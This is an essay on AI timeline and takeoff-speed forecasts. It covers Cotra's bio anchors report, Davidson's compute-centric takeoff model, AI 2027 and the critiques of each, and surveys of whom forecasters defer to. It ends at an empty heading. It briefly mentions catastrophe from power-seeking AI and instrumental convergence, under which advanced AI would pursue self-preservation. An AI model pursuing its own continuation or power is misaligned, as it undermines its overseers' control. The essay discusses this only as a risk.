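The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work out. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to become a capable adult, the total is 10^24 operations. That is only ten times what GPT-3 used, and GPT-3 did not come close to transforming the economy. This is a good reason to give the anchor a low weight. The figure of 10^15 comes from Carlsmith's report on the brain, so an error in that report would affect most of the table.

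Three of the anchors differ only in their horizon, which is how long the network has to run before it gets feedback. A network that needs a month for each training example uses about 260,000 times as much computation per example as one that needs ten seconds. The evolution anchor is the strangest. Cotra treated every animal except nematode worms as negligible because the worms are so numerous, as Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

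Cotra chose the weights in the right-hand column by her own judgement, since no experiment could have determined that the medium horizon should get 30 per cent and the long one 15. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she spread 90 per cent of her credence over the anchors and reserved the other 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

To turn an estimate of the computation needed into a date, Cotra needed three growth rates. She assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed at about the same pace. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to keep growing quickly until it reached about $200 billion, then by only 3 per cent a year. The model's median date was 2053, and Cotra's own median was about 2050.

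### Changing one assumption

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, shows that in Cotra's model, transformative AI arrives in 2050 if it needs about 10^36 FLOP, in 2043 if it needs a thousand times less, and in 2062 if it needs a thousand times more. Two people who agree on everything else could therefore put the date about fifteen to twenty years apart if one is sure that ten-second tasks are enough and the other is sure that month-long ones are necessary.

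The weights matter less than this suggests, because Cotra averaged over all the anchors. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander pointed out that the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel. Removing every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate. The nematode comparison that critics made fun of hardly affected the report's conclusion.

The growth rates have a larger effect. Suppose spending is already growing by 3 per cent a year. If hardware and algorithms both double every two and a half years, the computation a developer can effectively buy rises about 1.8 times a year, and a thousandfold increase takes almost twelve years. If algorithms double every year instead, the same increase takes seven years.

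Cotra had spent less time on this rate than on any other main part of the model, and wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow test than on a goal nobody has reached. She said many readers would want to change her figure. Alexander later concluded that this figure had contributed more than any other assumption to the error in her date.

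Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet and changing each input to the value he thought right. He got a median of about 2030, twenty years earlier than Cotra's date from the same method. When he described this in a 2025 thread, a sceptic asked why people didn't just admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo replied that in his case the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be certain, and he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe.

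### Yudkowsky's attack and Cotra's revision

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He thought brains and computers use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He also expected someone to find a new way of building AI, which a smooth rate of "algorithmic progress" couldn't represent. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build at any price in 1900 but many people could build by 1920.

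In 2008, Yudkowsky had himself used the size of the genome and the apparent simplicity of the brain to argue that a mind doesn't need a long program, but he had not used them to calculate a date.

Yudkowsky did not offer a rival distribution, but he acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. He argued that Cotra's date was too late whether or not she was right about existing methods. If they would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, and if they worked sooner than she thought, AI would also come sooner.

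Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, replied before the end of the month. He argued that most of Yudkowsky's objections applied only to people who used the report to pinpoint a date, whereas he and Cotra used it to set bounds. If developers could train a transformative AI by brute force around the middle of the century, he reasoned, a clever discovery would only bring the date forward, so the report showed that people shouldn't be confident transformative AI would take longer.

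This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't quite fit how people used the result. Cotra gave 2050 as her median, which people will naturally take as a best guess. If the calculation only shows how late AI might be, the best guess should be earlier.

Karnofsky also wrote that bio anchors was the largest input to his thinking about timelines that didn't rely on trust in other people. He had published summaries of the method, so he clearly understood it. But its numbers came from Cotra, and anyone who accepts the method and keeps those numbers is deferring to her on them.

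The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model, despite its complexity, depended on one or two inputs, above all the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for some of its most important rates. The spread of dates on Cotra's graph reflects her uncertainty about the anchors, but little of her uncertainty about algorithms.

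In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, become more confident that training on short tasks might be enough, and seen AI progress faster than she had expected. She also listed reasons for delay, including regulation and the size of the investments needed.

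### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson used the same framework to estimate how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to automating all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. At the 20 per cent point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson called the choice of 20 per cent fairly arbitrary, but noted that 5 per cent might reflect a single success such as driverless cars, and that by 50 per cent the world might already have changed beyond recognition.

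He treated takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" is needed to train the stronger AI than the weaker one. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so halving the number of operations an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

Davidson's best guess for the distance was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. The evidence pointed in different directions:

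- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than that of its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which gives about five orders of magnitude.
- Differences in brain size among people, and between people and chimpanzees, suggested only about two.
- If AI can do a fifth of all tasks after training on short ones but needs month-long training examples for the rest, the distance is more than five.

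The speed depends on how quickly developers improve chips and algorithms and increase spending. Leaving aside any help from AI, Davidson expected effective compute in the largest training run to grow about threefold a year, so takeoff would last eight years. If the distance were two orders of magnitude, takeoff would last only two or three years.

AI would also help with the research. Suppose it automates half the tasks in a laboratory. The researchers can then spend all their time on the other half, which doubles their output, and cheap AI labour on the automated half might raise the total increase to as much as eightfold. The laboratory then designs better chips and algorithms sooner, which leads to AI that can automate more tasks. A larger economy also has more money to spend on training. This is a version of Good's 1965 feedback loop that includes diminishing returns and human bottlenecks.

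A fuller model gave twelve years without these feedback loops and five with them. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from the range he thought reasonable, and the median fell to about three years. He also gave his own opinion, after allowing for things the model left out.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Model | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
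| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own median matches the model's, but his range is much wider, so quoting only "three years" leaves out his uncertainty. He gave a substantial jump in AI progress about a 6 per cent chance, which makes very short takeoffs more likely than in the model. He also expected delays in putting AI to use and gathering training data, which make long takeoffs more likely.

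Davidson's three years also cover a different period from takeoff as Bostrom defined it. They end when AI can do everything a human professional can, which is roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson guessed that getting from there to superintelligence would take less than a year, but he said this had not been his main focus. His model's median results are also close to the line between fast and slow takeoff in Christiano's test. In them, the world economy's doubling time is 8.4 years five years before full automation, 2.4 years two years before, and 0.7 years one year before. By rough interpolation, a complete four-year doubling narrowly fails to finish before the first one-year doubling starts, so a small change to the inputs could turn a fast takeoff into a slow one by Christiano's definition.

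Alexander explained the model to a wider audience in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He had previously called this sort of scenario "slow takeoff" but now agreed with Davidson that the name was misleading.

### A takeoff estimate with a timeline inside it

In Davidson's tests, takeoff speed depended most on how much computation it takes to train AGI. For this he used Cotra's distribution, with some adjustments. He raised the requirement tenfold because full automation is a higher bar than transformative AI, and cut the chance of needing more computation than evolution used from 10 per cent to 4 per cent.

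Davidson also tried a lower training requirement for AGI, with a median of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to about 2034. With a lower requirement, developers need less additional compute to reach AGI. They can also get much of that compute quickly by putting a larger share of the world's chips into a single training run, although they can make that jump only once.

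A person who adopts Davidson's three-year estimate is also relying, possibly without knowing it, on Cotra's views about brains, horizons and evolution. Davidson's median date of 2043 does not independently confirm Cotra's revised date of about 2040, because both build on bio anchors. Kokotajlo thought Cotra's requirement was much too high, which gave him a reason to expect a faster takeoff as well as an earlier one.

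Yudkowsky's objection to bio anchors also applies to the report. If a new kind of algorithm can do things the old one could not do with any amount of computation, a measure that converts all progress into computation will not capture the improvement. Davidson acknowledged that his framework assumes steady improvement within current methods and ignores training data as a separate input. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he focused on conclusions he thought would hold even for readers who rejected the framework.

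Others thought Davidson's forecast was too aggressive. Kannegieter studied the report, presented a review of it to Davidson, and published the review with Davidson's encouragement. It gave five separate arguments for later dates. These are mainly about timelines, so they don't directly show that takeoff would be slower. In Davidson's model, a longer takeoff can even bring AGI forward. For a given AGI training requirement, a wider gap between useful but limited AI and AGI means the limited AI arrives earlier and starts helping with the research.

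### Why people kept using the numbers

Cotra's and Davidson's reports are convenient even for people who disagree with them, because the reports give numbers that readers can use in their own calculations. An essay that argues for slow takeoff leaves readers with only a general impression. Cotra published her model as a program with inputs that readers could change, and Epoch put Davidson's model on a public website.

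Their length also helped make them reference points. Epoch AI notes that the bio anchors report runs to more than 200 pages and was still a draft. Checking all of it takes weeks, and anyone who offers a different date without doing similar work looks unprepared. Kokotajlo disagreed with Cotra about the date but called her report the best thing anyone had written on timelines. In a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, he compared it with climate models. He thought everyone should derive their timelines from some variation on it, rather than average it with other approaches.

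Cotra asked readers not to share her main graphs on social media, because many inputs were unsettled and the conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. But well over a hundred later posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum link to the draft. They include annual comparisons of AI safety charities, a 2022 essay on the expected impact of a career in AI safety, and a comment on career-advice research in the Philippines, posted within weeks of the release. In May 2021, on the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra discussed how her estimates should affect people's behaviour.

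These links show that people paid attention to bio anchors, though many were criticising it. Davidson's model is better evidence of reuse, because the borrowed distribution affects its results. His draft also spread. In March 2023 Garfinkel hosted a talk about it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023)), and in February 2025 a LessWrong post used the model to argue that a critical period might be starting.

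The reports' effect on grants is harder to establish. In December 2025 Yudkowsky wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were representative of the funder's view, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to start from roughly those premises. Carlsmith had put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent. Yudkowsky believed that the two reports' estimates determined Open Philanthropy's funding decisions, and asked insiders to contradict him.

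Several people contradicted Yudkowsky's take on Open Philanthropy's past AI beliefs. One reply said that many staff members had median timelines under thirty years and put the risk above 10 per cent, and that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at more urgent and dangerous scenarios. Toby Ord disputed Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford on the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In 2017 Ord had asked eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, including himself, to draw their timelines without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

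Ord's figures are good evidence that this group did not share a belief that AI was far off, and they are unusual because the participants answered separately. But he collected them three years before Cotra's report, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Both sides' claims about Open Philanthropy are recollections by people with a reputation at stake.

Even if Yudkowsky's account is right, the effect he describes isn't necessarily deference. Applicants who are told that the funder expects AI around 2050 have a reason to write proposals that make sense for 2050, whatever they believe. From outside, this looks like agreement, and a few years of such proposals could make 2050 seem like the field's opinion when applicants were only writing to fit the funder's date.

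### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published probability estimates about AI and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change them. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund closed before it could pay the prizes.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar competition the following year and awarded $225,000 in total (*AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023). Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Neither question was about takeoff speed, but one of the top prizes went to Pope's essay on why evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump.

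A prize of this kind is an unusual attempt to reduce deference, since it pays people to find mistakes in the funder's views. But Yudkowsky complained that all the money had predictably gone to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk, and he took this as a sign that the funder would tolerate criticism only from that side.

The winning entries alone can't show whether the judges were biased, because fair judges would also have chosen mostly essays arguing for lower risk if most of the good entries did. Testing for bias would require comparing the winners with the whole pool, or having judges score essays without knowing which conclusion they supported. Either way, the prizes reinforced the funder's position, because entrants had to argue about the funder's questions in the funder's terms, and judges paid by the funder decided whether they had succeeded.

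### Time horizons and "AI 2027"

By 2025 many people were starting from a measurement of AI systems instead of a comparison with brains. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gave AI systems software and reasoning tasks and recorded how long skilled people needed for the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the system completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

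Alexander credits bio anchors with introducing the phrase "time horizon". But Cotra used it to describe how long a network has to think for each training example, while METR uses it to describe the tasks a finished system can do.

METR's figure is useful for the same reason as Cotra's number: it is easy to extrapolate. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher assumed that the length of tasks AI could complete would double every 170 days, and calculated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability in about four years. That is between eight and nine doublings, an increase of almost 400 times, from about 26 minutes to a working month. The researcher thought AI research might speed up substantially at that point, but had little confidence in extending the trend that far.

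Two people can extend METR's trend separately and get similar dates without deferring to each other, but their estimates aren't independent, because any flaw in METR's tasks affects both. Both people also rely on the same judgement that a month-long horizon is the threshold that matters. The trend in time horizons doesn't by itself give a takeoff speed, since it shows how quickly AI is approaching some level but not what happens afterwards.

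The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, used METR's measurements in a larger model. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI becomes better than the best human programmers in early 2027 and superintelligent within about a year. The scenario therefore includes a takeoff speed as well as a date. One participant in the 2025 thread called "AI 2027" the AI safety community's most successful public output.

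The title of AI 2027 made the date more memorable than its authors' uncertainty about it. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2031 for AGI when it came out. Two versions of the group's model gave 2027 and 2028 for an AI that codes better than any human, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for the model being wrong. The group said on its website that 2027 was a plausible scenario rather than a confident prediction. Yudkowsky thought the title would damage their credibility when 2027 came, but he hadn't told them. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed it if he had.

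In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of his main targets was a version of the forecast in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take about 33 months, twenty take about 44, and infinitely many take 50. Starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter would raise the number of doublings needed from ten to twenty, but add only about eleven months. If every doubling took five months, the delay would be more than four years.

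The choice of curve therefore makes the model predict superhuman programmers within a few years, almost regardless of what AI can do today. titotal also thought METR's measurements gave too little support for this curve. His criticism resembles nostalgebraist's complaint about bio anchors, that a complicated model rests mostly on one assumption most readers won't notice.

The AI Futures Project accepted some of the corrections but defended the accelerating curve. It argued that an AI that could do tasks of any length as well as people would have no finite time horizon, so the trend must bend upwards before such an AI exists. This argument supports an eventual acceleration, but it doesn't show that it has already begun or that 10 per cent is the right rate. Lifland moved his median for AGI to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections.

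The later AI Futures Model resembles Davidson's in structure, with effective compute rising until it reaches a threshold. Cotra set her threshold by comparison with brains, while the AI Futures Project worked out how much effective compute would produce the time horizon of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had become only slightly earlier, and that it had also started using evidence of how much AI speeds up its users' work and how much revenue AI companies earn.

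## Whom do people defer to, and how strong is the evidence?

Cotra's and Davidson's reports gave readers numbers they could adopt, but links to the reports don't show how many readers took those numbers on trust. In October 2022 Sam Clarke, a researcher at GovAI, asked people whom they deferred to on AI timelines. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent survey about takeoff speed, so the evidence for deference on that question is indirect.

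### Clarke's suspicion

Clarke guessed that most dates for advanced AI came from the same ten or so people, based on his impression that few of those who gave dates had worked out a view of their own. He worried that people would become too sure of their dates, and that hearing the same answer repeatedly would make them think the community had mostly solved the problem. He also worried that groups who talk mainly to one another would settle on similar dates for no good reason.

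He had no data at that point, but some readers offered anecdotes in the discussion under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. One reader had spoken in 2018 to more than a dozen people who said AI was about to pass a certain threshold. Almost none of them could explain why, except that smart people they trusted thought so. The reader questioned a couple of them and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so all of these opinions may have come from him.

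The prediction came true about a year later, so the people who trusted Hassabis had the right belief. If they made a mistake, it was treating one another's agreement as independent confirmation. However, the reader was recalling conversations from four years earlier and no longer remembered the threshold.

### The 2022 survey

Clarke advertised the survey in the same post, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered. Each ranked the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that the most common answers were "myself", meaning the respondent's own inside view, and Ajeya Cotra. Both came up at least twice as often as any other answer.

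Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Respondents named each of them at least roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, was among the less common answers. Clarke had expected more people to name it, and more to name the surveys of AI researchers led by Katja Grace.

The survey's written summary gives ratios, which don't show what share of respondents relied on Cotra. The ratio would be the same if 50 respondents had named her and 25 had named Kokotajlo, or if 30 had named her and 15 had named him. More than half the sample would have relied on her to some extent in the first case, but only a third in the second.

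A simple count also treats a third choice the same as a first. Clarke therefore calculated a second score, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed slightly, but "myself" and Cotra were still well ahead, so respondents weren't just adding Cotra as an afterthought.

Some of the people on the list share assumptions, so Clarke and a collaborator, mccaffary, also grouped them. In *AI timelines deference*, mccaffary took co-writing a report, or repeatedly expressing similar views in public, as a sign that people's views were highly correlated. One cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report, which respondents could name separately from Cotra, its author. Clarke labelled this cluster "Open Philanthropy" but said he didn't mean the label as a substantive claim. Another cluster contained Yudkowsky and MIRI, and Kokotajlo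 had a category to himself.

Three of the five people respondents named most often therefore belong to one cluster. Even Kokotajlo is partly connected to it, because he reached a median of about 2030 by changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet. People who defer to him will expect AI much sooner than those who defer to her, but a flaw in the structure of her model could mislead both groups.

The results support Clarke's suspicion that people rely heavily on the same few sources, but not his figure of ten, because the survey recorded at most three names per person and did not ask where the people named had got their views. Clarke found more variety among the names than he had expected, and more people who said they relied on themselves.

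Other groups may choose different sources. Vasco Grilo, a forum user, pointed out that Epoch AI had given more weight to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety than Clarke's respondents did, and less to Cotra.

### What "myself" might mean

The 91 respondents were volunteers who had probably found the survey through a post about the dangers of hidden deference. People who had adopted a forecast date without much thought had little reason to respond. Even a random sample of 91 would have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, and nobody knows how much these respondents differed from the forums' other users.

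Clarke thought that people with inside views might have been more eager to respond, because it is "cool to say you have inside views". Another user doubted that anonymity would solve this, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own. That user suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?"

One respondent later couldn't remember whether they had written "inside view", but thought it likely, and felt they had been too eager to claim one. They described having confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions that came at least as much from the people around them as from evidence. They knew that Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and that Kokotajlo had said five or seven years, and said "the vibes have trickled down to me". They would have given both forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first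 time.

This is only one person, but the same thing could easily have happened to others. Someone who has absorbed a number without noticing will sincerely report an independent view, so some respondents who answered "myself" were probably relying on Cotra or Kokotajlo. Conversely, a respondent who studied Cotra's report, tried to find fault with it and was persuaded might still answer "Cotra", although by Clarke's definition they would not be deferring to her.

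Clarke acknowledged that respondents may have drawn this line in different places. For example, someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and gets 2030 has chosen the inputs but taken the rest of the model on trust. On the LessWrong copy of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a commenter wrote that he had spent a couple of days gathering data and building a simple model, and now deferred to that. He could reasonably have answered "myself" or named the model.

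Even a person who weighs every argument carefully may depend on whoever chose the arguments. One reader asked whether people who give technical reasons for a date would mention the counterarguments if they knew them. If a newcomer hears six good arguments for 2035 from friends who all expect 2035, the newcomer's opinion partly reflects which arguments the friends chose to share.

Another reader described "anti-deference", which the survey could not record. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that deep learning cannot lead to AGI, some people in AI safety may become more confident that AGI is near, because they distrust him. His opinion would then influence theirs, but they would not list him as someone they defer to.

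Respondents would probably have named different people if Clarke had asked about takeoff speed. Cotra's report gave a date but did not estimate a takeoff speed, and Davidson had not yet published his report. Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about takeoff in public the year before. A respondent could have deferred to Cotra on when AI will arrive, Christiano on how fast it will then improve, and Yudkowsky on how dangerous it will be.

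### The reaction to "Death with Dignity"

In April 2022, six months before the survey, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post known as "Death with Dignity". He presented AI killing everyone as virtually certain, and wrote that people could at best hope to die with dignity. Ben Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* mostly in response to this post.

Garfinkel later argued that the reaction to Yudkowsky's post was evidence of deference. The post had a large effect even though it contained no significant new arguments, and he couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as large an effect. In his reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he concluded that Yudkowsky's beliefs, as well as his arguments, clearly influenced people.

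This could happen even if every reader behaved sensibly. Suppose Ana concludes from her own reading that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and she gives Yudkowsky's opinion a weight of 20 per cent. If she assumes he puts the chance at 60 per cent, her all-things-considered estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 per cent. If she then learns that he puts it at 99 per cent, she should raise that estimate to about 28 per cent, even though she has read no new arguments.

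But nobody measured what readers believed before and after the post. The people who reacted to it included some who disagreed, such as Garfinkel. Others may have reread Yudkowsky's older arguments and found them convincing, or felt frightened without changing their estimates. By June Yudkowsky had also published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, so any change in opinion later that year could have come from arguments rather than deference.

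Garfinkel reached his conclusion partly because he had met people who thought Yudkowsky was virtually the only person able to think clearly about the risk, and partly because anecdotes about new members of the community had worried him. He noted that Yudkowsky did not ask for this trust and had often warned against excessive deference.

Richard Ngo objected strongly to Garfinkel's essay but agreed that "a bunch of people are overindexing on Yudkowsky's views". His agreement is more credible evidence that some people relied heavily on Yudkowsky because he was otherwise a critic of the essay. However, Ngo also thought that most effective altruists gave Yudkowsky's views too little weight, and neither he nor Garfinkel had counted how many people fell into either group.

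The episode is therefore reasonable evidence that some people deferred to Yudkowsky about risk, but weak evidence of how many did. It provides very little evidence of deference about takeoff speed, because a reader who adopted his estimate of the danger may have adopted his belief in fast takeoff too, or may have thought that a slow takeoff would be just as deadly.

### Whom Cotra defers to

Around the beginning of 2025, Cotra wrote a comment looking back at a timelines discussion she had joined about a year earlier. Her timelines had become much shorter since then, mainly because AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She had funded tests of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had thought AI systems would need two or three years to master them, but they seemed likely to do it in a year or a year and a half.

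She added that on timelines "I now defer heavily to Ryan and people in his reference class", meaning Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and engineers at Redwood and METR. She thought they understood the conceptual arguments as deeply as she did and had far more practical experience with the latest AI systems, which she still did not use regularly in her work. She trusted employees of AI companies less because they seemed to think less rigorously about the arguments, and some had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025.

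One piece of evidence on the other side was that AI agents were still useless to Cotra personally. She couldn't tell whether this meant that their impressive test results would not carry over to real work, and was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" that it didn't matter much.

This is better evidence than the reaction to "Death with Dignity", because Cotra described her own beliefs and explained why she trusted particular people. It shows that the person named in a survey can also be deferring to others. Anyone who adopted Cotra's date in 2025 was also relying on Greenblatt and his colleagues, perhaps without having heard of them. If they then found that Greenblatt gave a similar date, the agreement would have been weaker evidence for the date than it seemed.

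But Cotra made her comment more than two years after Clarke's survey, so it doesn't show that respondents who named her in 2022 were indirectly relying on anyone else. She also had her own evidence and might have shortened her timelines without Greenblatt. She has since joined METR's technical staff, according to Wiblin, who interviewed her for a podcast, so anyone who now names Cotra and METR as separate sources is naming a researcher and her employer.

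### What a survey about takeoff could ask

No survey from 2023 to 2026 appears to have asked whom people defer to on takeoff speed, though several studies have asked related questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people in AI safety about what human-level AI would look like, what the field should try to achieve and what mistakes it had made. The interviews focused more on people's opinions than on where they came from.

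In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AGI. The median answer was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Such close agreement could come from deference, shared evidence, or who was invited.

One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos by central figures in the field, and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading any memos. The poll can't settle this, because the organisers asked attendees what they believed but not why.

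Another group of researchers tested whether AI experts knew some basic ideas in AI safety. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. If everyone answered both questions, at least 57 per cent agreed without having heard of one of the main arguments for concern. Some of them were presumably deferring, but others may have been worried about something else, such as terrorists using AI.

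A survey about takeoff would have to avoid the words "fast" and "slow", since people define them differently. Respondents could instead estimate the chance that AI goes from matching human professionals at every task to far surpassing them within one year. They would give their independent impression and their all-things-considered view separately. They would also estimate what the people they trust would answer.

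These three numbers are enough to calculate a deference weight. Suppose a respondent's independent impression is 10 per cent, the people they trust would say 60, and their all-things-considered view is 30. The respondent has moved 20 of the 50 points towards the people they trust, so their deference weight is 40 per cent. The calculation requires that people can separate their independent impression from their all-things-considered view. One reader of Clarke's post warned that this is hard and that the two "bleed into each other over time".

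Respondents could divide 100 points among the people, models and arguments that shaped their view, instead of ranking three names, with an option for "I don't know where I got this". The researchers could then put the same questions to the people named most often, and continue until they reached people who relied mainly on their own work. This would directly test Clarke's guess about ten people. A random sample from a conference's attendance list, with reminders to those who didn't reply, would be more representative than volunteers from a forum.

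Another of Clarke's readers suggested an experiment in which people give a probability, see an estimate from an expert or a non-expert, and then give their own again. The reader proposed that people with no earlier evidence on the question should multiply the two sets of odds to get their new estimate. Someone at 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) who sees an estimate of 60 per cent (3 to 2) should move to odds of 3 to 8, or about 27 per cent. Someone who moved to 55 per cent would be giving the other person's estimate much more weight than the rule allows.

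Surveying the same people every few months would also help. If a researcher had started in early 2022, the answers from before and after April would show how much "Death with Dignity" changed people's estimates, and whether their views on takeoff speed changed too.

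## What did the 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's track record show?

The reaction to "Death with Dignity" is evidence that some people deferred to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't show whether he deserved that deference. In 2022 two critics tried to find out by examining his past predictions, and a long argument followed, mostly about timelines and the danger from AI. Only one of the main examples was directly about takeoff speed.

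### A record nobody could score

In May 2022 the LessWrong user Jotto999 published *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Yudkowsky had been mocking Metaculus forecasters, saying they kept updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that a better forecaster would have taken six years earlier. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had never published forecasts that would let anyone check this claim. Jotto999 compared him to a market commentator who keeps warning of trouble, says nobody can predict when a recession will come, and takes credit whenever prices fall.

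Jotto999 argued that predictions count as a track record only if the forecaster writes them down beforehand, words them clearly enough that people will agree on whether they came true, and attaches probabilities to them. There must also be enough of them to rule out luck. Ten is too few because someone who gets only seven right out of ten predictions made with 90 per cent confidence looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 7 per cent of the time. Luck would not plausibly explain getting only seventy right out of a hundred such predictions, as long as they were about unrelated events.

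By this standard, Yudkowsky had no track record, good or bad. He had told Christiano that events since his 2008 debate with Hanson had supported his views more than Hanson's, and that he had been right early about the importance of AGI. Jotto999 described these claims as opinions formed after the fact. The post credits Yudkowsky for a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan and for agreeing to one with Christiano, but two bets are too few to tell whether someone is calibrated.

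Yudkowsky had said he avoided naming years because he feared that the probabilities he stated would be worse than his intuitions, and that dates might harm people's mental health. Jotto999 answered the first worry by citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that people get better at stating probabilities with practice. The worry about mental health seemed odd because Yudkowsky had been telling people for years that they were doomed.

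Some of Yudkowsky's defenders said a person's answers to questions about the next few years can't show how good their judgement is about the next thirty. Jotto999 accepted that most people may be hopeless at thirty-year questions, but thought anyone calibrated over three years would have a better chance than someone who wasn't. This is plausible, though Jotto999's post offers no data on thirty-year forecasts.

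Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, gave a better defence of long-range judgement the following month, in the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought that the visible quality of a person's reasoning, and how well their ideas explain what has already happened, matter at least as much as past predictions. People can't test most claims about AGI with a simple experiment, so ignoring the arguments would mean discarding most of the evidence. This is good advice for readers who can judge the arguments, but they have the least need to defer. A newcomer deciding whom to trust about takeoff may not be able to tell whether an argument is strong or just confidently stated.

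Jotto999's test also disqualifies nearly everybody else. A later reviewer complained that the post focused too much on Yudkowsky, when few people in the community had a significant forecasting record. Yudkowsky himself had complained that Christiano lacked one. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer Christiano's prediction of a slow takeoff to Yudkowsky's prediction of a fast one.

### Garfinkel's case

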